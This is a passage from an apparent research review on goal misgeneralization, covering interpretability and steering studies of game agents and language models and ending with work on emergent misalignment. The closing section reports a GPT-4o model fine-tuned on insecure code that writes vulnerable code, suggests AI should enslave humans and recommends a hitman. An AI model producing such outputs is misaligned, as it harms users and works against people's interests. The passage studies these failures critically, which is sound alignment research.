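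The closest counterpart in language models so far is in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers and often supply the reward for its training. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices can be ambiguous because people value different things. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with 100 heads to represent different interpretations of the same choices.

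Their method, HyRe, has no disagreement penalty. Instead, it adds the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head's output, which tends to keep the heads different as they learn. Nothing guarantees that they will stay different. After training, HyRe tests every head on a few labelled comparisons from a particular user or task and gives head k the weight

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j),

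where L_k is the number of comparisons that the head gets wrong. A head with no errors therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with three. This is a softer choice than in DivDis, which keeps one head and discards the rest.

The experimenters tested two sizes of reward model on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The label counts are for each dataset in the collection.

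| Version | Accuracy, 2 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Several heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, chosen using the test answers | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gains over the original models are small, and the smaller model needed five labels just to match its original version. The last row is more interesting for the question of ambiguity because it shows that much better combinations of heads existed than could be found with a handful of labels.

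A test with two conflicting standards shows more clearly what the heads had learned. With the heads weighted equally, the reward model picked the more helpful answer in 66.3% of one set of comparisons and the more harmless answer in 50.9% of another. Reweighting the heads with examples about harmlessness changed these figures to 64.2% and 57.7%, so the same training data had produced some heads that leaned further towards harmlessness than others. None of the weightings came near the 73.3% that a model fine-tuned on harmlessness reached on the harmlessness comparisons, but that model fell to 32.1% on helpfulness.

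HyRe did not improve results on four datasets where the inputs themselves had changed, including satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that the heads had not learned the required behaviour. The same problem may limit the method's use for goal misgeneralization, where the new situation often differs from training in ways the training labels did not cover.

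A reward model judges finished answers and does not act, so its heads show which standards fit the preference data. A language model trained with that reward could learn any of those standards, or a proxy for one. None of these studies trained disagreeing heads on a language-model agent. Doing so would require a pool of unlabelled scenarios in which different goals lead to different actions. If the agent plans over many steps, two heads might also choose different actions at one point even though both actions serve the same goal.

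## A maze-solving network: finding the goal in its activations

DivDis trains new heads, so it does not show what an existing agent has learned. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals in the activations of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had already trained.

The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese, as in Maze I. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen versions of the agent, numbered 1 to 15. For version n, they placed the cheese at random in the n × n squares at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied version 5, a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each of these layers applies the same small filters across its whole input, so the inner layers keep the rough layout of the maze.

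When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the same network, reports that the mouse very rarely got stuck somewhere else.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the mouse's choice from the layout of the maze. They used 5,239 mazes with a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

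A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three was larger. Leaving out one distance at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
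| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The effect of the last distance is surprising, because the mouse has to walk around the walls, so only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby prompts the mouse to pursue it. The evidence for this is thin, since leaving the distance out lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. They also fitted the regression to versions 3 to 15 of the network, and this distance had no effect in three of the thirteen and the opposite effect in one. The other two distances reduced cheese-seeking in all thirteen.

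### Information that is present and information that is used

About halfway through the network, the activations consist of 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 channels that are each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through pictures of the channels and found 11 whose activations followed the cheese when it moved.

This shows that the cheese's position can be read from the activations, but the network might not use it. Suppose that two activations, a and b, are both 1 when the cheese is on the left and 0 otherwise, and that the later layers score a move to the left as

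score = 1 × a + 0 × b.

A probe can read the position of the cheese perfectly from b, although b has no effect on the score. Recordings of the network in normal operation can't show that b has no effect, because a and b always change together, just as the coin and the end wall always appeared together in CoinRun's training levels. To show it, an experimenter has to change b while holding a fixed and see that the score stays the same.

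Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the 11 channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels affect the mouse only through the position of the cheese, a replacement from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. In 200 mazes, such a replacement changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. The mouse's moves therefore depend on the cheese position encoded in these channels, and to a lesser extent on something else in them.

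A second measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place, so about 70% of the change did not depend on the cheese's location. For 11 channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts, but point out that an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

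### Redirecting the mouse

They then edited the channels by hand. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square, often made the mouse head for that square and ignore the cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. There is only one direct route to each square, and they scored it by the geometric mean of the probabilities of its t moves:

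P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t).

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with smaller edits to all 11 channels. Even a mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. The averages also include squares of varying difficulty. Those far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target, though the edits helped at every distance.

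Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese outside the 11 channels.

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse with whole sets of activations. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to move towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. They computed a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version in which a path led further into the corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

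### A different goal or different cheese?

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. A simpler explanation is that the channels record where the cheese is. A mouse whose goal was always "go to the cheese" would also go to the marked square if the edit made the network register cheese there.

The cheese vector also behaves like a record of the cheese's position. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. If the vector controlled how strongly the mouse favoured cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should make the mouse pursue cheese more.

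The top-right vector is a better candidate for part of a goal. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. But the vector comes from two mazes with different paths, so it may only represent an open path at the top right. Subtracting the vector also has no effect, which is odd if it represents a priority.

The experiments show that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese's position as recorded in the network, and they identify some of the places where the network records it. They do not explain why the mouse chooses the cheese in one maze and the corner in another.

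### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. This is a reasonable description of its behaviour, because "go to the cheese" is wrong in 28.6% of the mazes with a decision square and "go to the corner" is wrong in most of the others. But two explanations with a single goal are also worth considering.

One possible explanation is that the mouse values both the cheese and the corner, and weighs each against how far it must walk to get there. But the number of steps from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the choice no better than always guessing "cheese" (70.9% against 71.4%). This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the distance might still help predict the choice when combined with other distances.

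The other possibility is that the mouse always seeks cheese, but goes to the usual place when it doesn't notice any. This would explain why it tends to ignore cheese far from the corner, where the maze is least like those in training. However, the mouse also sometimes ignored the strong artificial signal in channel 55, so failing to detect the cheese probably doesn't fully explain its behavior.

The effects of the two steering vectors could be combined, which is weak evidence that the network learned several goals, because one would expect this if partly separate mechanisms drove the mouse to the cheese and to the corner. What the network learned also depends on its training. Versions 1 and 2, which were trained with cheese that hardly varied in position, never went for cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. For version 5, the most useful description of the learned goal is a rule with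 an error rate. The mouse goes to the cheese if the cheese is close to both the mouse and the corner, and otherwise goes to the corner. Predictions based on these two distances are wrong about 18% of the time.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Researchers had already edited a game agent's internals to check their interpretation of it. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a CoinRun network with five convolutional layers in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They calculated how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the critic's value estimate, then grouped the channels into a few features, including ones for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

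To remove a feature with direction v, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along v. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the agent:

| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
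| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted. (The rise in the last column of the third row may be because enemies can change direction.) But removing the buzzsaw feature caused only 39% as many extra deaths as making buzzsaws invisible, so the network had other ways of detecting them. As in the maze network, the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

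Hilton and colleagues did not remove the coin feature, so their edits don't show whether the agent pursued the coin. Their value calculations don't show this either because, as they point out, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. The network's internals therefore have the same ambiguity as the training data.

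### When features are interpretable

Hilton and colleagues found clear features only in the layer that detects objects, and only in networks trained on many game levels. They propose a "diversity hypothesis", which holds that a network develops features people can understand at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, only if its training data vary enough at that level, and that such variety is usually sufficient. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has few visual patterns and simple rules of movement.

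To test this, they trained two networks on each of several numbers of levels, and two researchers rated how many of the features made sense. The table gives averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The ratings were subjective. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues still consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

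If it is right, a model's goals would be harder to identify, because its features would be hardest to interpret for exactly those aspects of the environment that did not vary in training, such as the coin's position relative to the wall.

### Reading plans in Sokoban

Later work has focused on planning. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned the game without a built-in model of it. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one step to the next.

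Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw game state. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. They tested this on 200 handmade levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route. When they added the vectors in the network's last layer, the agent completed the level by the longer route in 98.8% of the agent-route cases and 80.6% of the box-route cases. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%, though the first varied greatly from one random vector to another.

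Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on a network of the same type in much harder levels. For a probe with direction p and activations h, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖².

They report how well each probe predicts (its F1 score, which is 100 for perfect predictions) alongside how often editing along it changes the agent's action as intended:

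| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicts almost as well as the probe for box directions, but editing the activations along it has about a ninth of the effect. A high prediction score is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the information.

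A failed edit isn't conclusive either. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations at only one square, so other squares still held contradictory information, and stronger edits could make the agent act at random. The probe can also be at fault. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory instead of using probes. They found 59 "path channels", most of which each represent movement in one direction. Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe when any alternative move counted as a success. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

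They also erased what different channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more than 37 path channels, they also tried erasing a random 37 of them, which still caused a 41.3% drop.

### A plan is not yet a goal

A plan is a sequence of future actions, while a goal determines which plans are better than others. The Sokoban interventions mostly changed plans. In the 2024 experiments, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it once the editing stopped, which suggests that its goal had not changed.

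The later paper comes closer to finding a goal. It describes how the network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets and weakens routes that run into walls, and how the strongest route suppresses the others. Some channels mark where the targets are but, like the cheese channels, don't explain why the agent pushes boxes onto the targets.

The 2024 study looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels work somewhat like a value function, because their strength determines which route the network selects. They conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

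They also found a small difference between this value and the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 of reward for each step, but the strength of a path channel doesn't reflect the length of the route. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes. "Take the route that connects first" is therefore a proxy for "take the shortest route". The researchers found it by studying the network's mechanism, which makes it the best evidence in these studies that internals can reveal a proxy.

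For the main objective, however, the Sokoban training data fit no obvious alternative to "put the boxes on the targets", so the work does not show that the method can distinguish between two goals that both fit the data. Reading plans might still help a tester see where an agent is heading before it gets there, since the box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But in an ordinary CoinRun level, a plan to reach the coin would look the same as a plan to reach the wall.

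### Knowing what to look for

The researchers in all these studies relied a great deal on prior knowledge and their own judgment. Mini and colleagues knew from the mouse's earlier behaviour that it pursued either the cheese or the corner, and they used those two places to define the decision square. They picked this network because they thought it would be interesting, according to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a post about the same work. They looked by eye for channels that tracked the cheese, and tuned the strength of their edits. Bush and colleagues likewise chose what their probes should predict before training them.

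The interventions are still evidence despite this, because they could have failed. But the studies tested whether researchers can find a representation they already suspect, which is easier than discovering an unknown goal. In a stricter test, researchers would use a network's internals to predict where it will go in new mazes, without having watched it play.

Researchers would also need to know how much of the network they had failed to understand. In a Sokoban-playing network, researchers examined all 96 channels of its memory but could not interpret 21 of them, even though the network has only 1.29 million parameters and its activations line up with the squares of the game.

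## A language model in a grid world: actions compared with activations

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, has roughly 15,000 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, and no part of its architecture corresponds to the squares of a grid. Arghal and colleagues had the model navigate mazes and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They then trained probes to find out what information about the maze its activations contain.

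The model receives the whole grid as text, one symbol per square, and is told to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. It reasons briefly before each move, then answers up, down, left or right. Arghal and colleagues had also tried hiding distant squares, but GPT-OSS-20B then kept backtracking and heading for known dead ends, as did the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. This made it hard to tell a lack of skill from a different goal.

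The model ran ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes with no loops. The main score, action accuracy, is the share of moves that were optimal, meaning that they lay on a shortest route found by the A* search algorithm. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes without loops.

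A second metric, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the agent's move frequencies with those of an optimal policy that chooses evenly between equally good moves. It penalises preferences that don't affect accuracy, so an agent that always picks the same one of two equally good moves has perfect accuracy but a divergence of 0.31, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

### Mirrored and rotated grids

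A mirrored level would help show whether the CoinRun agent learned to move right or to get away from the start. Arghal and colleagues applied this kind of change to all their grids by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them (exchanging rows and columns), and swapping the start with the goal. These changes preserve each grid's size, wall density and shortest route length, so the task stays equally difficult.

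None of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on any metric. For action accuracy, the p-values ran from 0.18 to 0.84.

How much this rules out depends on where the goal was in the original grids. If it was usually in the same area, an agent that had only learned to go there would have done much worse after a reflection. If the goal was placed at random, the test could miss a milder bias. For example, if an agent is good at moving right and poor at moving left, a reflection would hurt it on grids with the goal to the right and help it on grids with the goal to the left, so the differences would cancel out. Comparing the two groups separately would reveal the bias.

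### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also built a maze in which a locked door blocked the way, so the agent had to fetch a key first. The agent reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led towards the key.

Action accuracy was 97.2%, so the 75% applies to only 2.8% of moves, and about 2% of all moves were detours towards the key. Some of these would have happened by accident. In open space, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square. If only one move is optimal, one or two of the other three lead towards the key, so an agent that made mistakes at random would approach the key in a third to two thirds of those mistakes.

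In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, which would be unlikely if it chose between the routes at random. But it might have preferred that route even without the key. Arghal and colleagues also ran the layout without the key, but they don't report how often the agent passed through the key's square. They do report that routes with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. This is hard to interpret because the model's choices vary, so two runs without the key would also differ. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference of about four runs, which could easily be chance.

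Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress this association. If so, the model's behavior with the useless key is the closest their study comes to goal misgeneralization. In a game where every key opens something, "collect keys" and "collect the keys you need" lead to the same moves, as they did for the agent trained on Keys and Chests.

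The prompt itself suggests another explanation. It describes the key as something that can unlock doors, stresses that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door, and gives an example grid containing both. The agent may have gone for the key because the instructions drew attention to it. A third possibility is that any unusual symbol in an open grid attracts the model. Two further versions of the test, which Arghal and colleagues did not run, would separate these explanations:

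| Explanation | Object renamed "stone", door rules kept | Object still a key, door rules removed |
|---|---|---|
| Training associated keys with progress | Attraction weakens | Attraction remains |
| The instructions draw attention to the object | Attraction remains | Attraction weakens |
| Any unusual symbol attracts the model | Attraction remains | Attraction remains |

### Decoding a map

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason and again just before it gave its answer. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Applying the probe to every square gives a decoded map of the grid.

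Using activations from before the reasoning, a small neural network correctly identified 75.7% of squares on 11 × 11 grids, and a linear probe identified 39.1%. The neural network could have got part of its score from the coordinates alone. If the outer ring is always wall, as in the prompt's example, 40 of the 121 squares are the same in every grid.

The neural network was better at finding the agent and the goal than at finding walls. It recognised the agent's square in 72–100% of cases and the goal's in 83–99%, depending on grid size, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. When the experimenters took only the most probable square for each, the average error was under two steps, even on the largest grids.

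Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the probes that the model encodes the map non-linearly. However, the linear probe could hardly have succeeded. For activations a and a square at (x, y), its score for each label c has the form

score_c = w_c · a + u_c x + v_c y + b_c.

Suppose one activation were 1 exactly when square (3, 5) held a wall. This encoding is as simple as possible, but the activation would raise the "wall" score of every square by the same amount. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

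The gap nearly disappeared when the probes predicted the number of steps to the goal, which doesn't require coordinates. Before the reasoning, the linear probe was off by 3.40 steps on average and the neural network by 3.16.

After the reasoning, the map became harder to decode, and the neural network probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%. The next move became easier to decode. Another probe, which predicted the agent's next ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the surroundings to representing information used to choose a move.

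The probe also found some information about longer plans. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. That baseline is too low, because an agent often keeps going in the same direction. If each move repeats the previous one with probability 0.6, a probe that always predicts "right" for all five moves would succeed in 0.25 × 0.6⁴, or about 3%, of cases.

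### Wrong goal or wrong picture

Bellot and colleagues showed that a surprising choice may come from a different belief about the world, not a different goal. A decoded map could help distinguish them. Suppose the goal is above the agent, but the agent goes left. If the decoded map also shows the goal above, the agent may be pursuing something else. If the map shows the goal on the left, the move is consistent with an agent that seeks the right goal but is wrong about where it is.

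Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the optimal moves on each decoded map as well as on the true grid. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among the moves that were not optimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

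The moves that are optimal on only one of the two maps provide a stricter test. Their approximate shares follow from the published percentages:

| Grid size | Optimal on both | Only on the true grid | Only on the decoded map | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 89% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 9 × 9 | 86% | 9% | 2% | 3% |
| 11 × 11 | 66% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| 13 × 13 | 65% | 14% | 13% | 7% |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 13% | 13% | 8% |

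If the agent acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid wherever the two call for different moves. At every size, its moves fit the true grid at least as well. The model evidently has information about the grid that the probe misses. A wrong internal map could therefore explain 57.9% of the errors, but it may have caused far fewer.

Arghal and colleagues think the decoded maps did worse in the comparison because they reduced each blurred map to one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions instead, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the true grid did. But adding candidates can only increase the number of moves that count as optimal. For example, if an agent is in an open room, one candidate goal to the upper right and another to the lower left make all four moves optimal. Repeating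 the analysis with randomly chosen squares near the true positions would show how much of the improvement comes from the model's activations.

In a summary for general readers, Arghal and colleagues say that an error can come not only from a wrong picture of the grid or a wrong goal, but also from the agent's inability to work out the right sequence of actions. On the largest grids, about two fifths of the non-optimal moves were also non-optimal on the decoded map, and these could come from poor planning or from another goal. A tester who suspects a particular goal, such as reaching the key, could check whether these moves are optimal for that goal on the decoded map. The probes in this study had no label for keys or doors, so they could not show whether the agent went for the useless key because it had registered a door that wasn't there.

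### Changing the activations

All of this assumes that the agent uses the information the probe decodes, but a successful probe cannot show that it does. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to test this assumption. They took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. While the model worked on one grid, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other.

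Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, which included the layers and positions that the probes had used. Replacing them in all layers at once did change the move, but only at the positions that hold the grid or at the position just before the answer. This result is much less informative, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is nearly the same as giving it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer can transfer the other answer.

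Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information may be spread over several layers, in which case editing one layer would not be enough. There is no causal evidence yet that the decoded map guides the agent's moves. The evidence was stronger for the maze-solving mouse, because editing a single activation often redirected it.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A purely behavioural approach can also separate a lack of skill from a lack of pursuit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. Their score is

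GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀]).

R measures success at the task, π is the model's actual behaviour and π₀ is random behaviour. The maximum is over all policies π_c with the model's level of capability. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm and the best pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model can measure well enough to reach 17.3 cm on average but only reaches 16.6 cm. Its score is (16.6 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.7. A model that reaches the same height but can't measure well enough to exceed it would score 1.

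To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first ask it only to determine the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate towers built by a model that makes errors of this size but always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. Other tasks add steps, such as planning two towers of equal height and building them. They test each of these steps separately too.

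The experimenters tested eight models available in early 2025, and most did not make full use of their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The length of the larger task doesn't fully explain this. Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves. Prompts that encouraged the models to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

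The same formula applies to a game agent. Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent beat their random script by 3.63 percentage points, and the script missed 44.50% of the moved coins. If the agent had the skill to reach every coin, and the script stands in for random behaviour in the formula, the agent's score for pursuing the coin is 3.63/44.50, or about 0.08. From this score, a tester could tell that the agent was using its skill for something other than reaching the coin, but not what. To find out, the tester would have to calculate a score for each candidate goal, such as moving right.

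A model could also score low because it can do each step but can't work out how the steps fit together, although Everitt and colleagues found that their models nearly always had the right idea. They also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with taking many measurements. In that case, a model that seemed to lack effort would be pursuing another goal.

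### When the goal is in the prompt

In both studies, the experimenters gave the model its goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues state that they did not measure pursuit of any other goal, such as one acquired in fine-tuning. Arghal and colleagues named the target square in GPT-OSS-20B's instructions, so they could test their tools on a case with a known answer. They did not recover a goal that a model had learned from ambiguous training data. The attraction to the key may come from such learning, but nobody has examined the training data that might have caused it.

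A later study of a coding model suggests that this difference could matter a lot for methods that look inside a model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the model lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose combined output encodes the next task. Unlike the single-layer edits in the grid world, their interventions worked. When they transferred this output to a program in another language, the model wrote code for the transferred task in that language about 87% of the time.

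Sen Sharma and colleagues then changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list of tasks, and the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. They conclude that the model repeatedly compares the code written so far with the description in the prompt, rather than carrying a goal forward as it writes.

A goal acquired in training has no such description to consult or replace. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried to read out rules that the prompt only implied through examples. The readout was correct in 36.2% of cases, averaged over 39 kinds of task. Accuracy was above 80% for antonyms but below 20% for English-to-Spanish translation. Even in these tests, the prompt contained the examples that defined the rule.

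## Language models fine-tuned on data with more than one reading

By their own account, Shah and colleagues were the first to apply the idea of goal misgeneralization to a model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. In their Gopher experiment, every example dialogue had two unknown variables, while the test expressions had between none and three. Three readings of the examples (rules that fit all ten) predict different numbers of questions:

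| Unknowns in the expression | "Ask for each value you lack" | "Ask two questions" | "Ask for each value you lack, but ask at least once" | What Gopher did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Asked a needless question |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Asked for the missing value |
| 2, as in the examples | 2 | 2 | 2 | Asked for both values |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Asked for all three |

Gopher's responses to expressions with one and three unknowns rule out the reading "ask two questions". Only an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, can distinguish the other two readings. Given that expression, Gopher asked a needless question before answering correctly. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) report in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that it always asked at least one question before answering.

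The full prompt was less ambiguous than its examples because it included an instruction to give the value of the expression once the values of all variables were known. For 6 + 2, which has no variables, this means answering immediately. Gopher followed the pattern in the examples instead.

*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Because this changes the model itself, a wrong reading of the data can affect every later conversation, whereas a prompt affects only one.

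### Insecure code and off-topic questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about their paper in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

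These off-topic questions helped distinguish between two goals that both fit the training answers: a narrow one, "write insecure code", and a much broader one, such as "act against people's interests". A model that had learned only the narrow goal would answer as it did before fine-tuning when a user says they are bored, wants to make a quick buck, or asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. But when asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reprints another exchange, in which a user says she is fed up with her husband and the model recommends a hitman. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

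They also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | Code in the training answers | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

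The educational dataset applies counterfactual variation to the training data. It keeps the answers from the insecure dataset and changes only the requests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the broad effect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it explains the answer without malicious intent, since the assistant is doing what the user asked.

### How often models learn the broad reading

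The 20% rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers picked the eight main questions after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions those researchers had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this criterion with both random seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three more met it with one seed.

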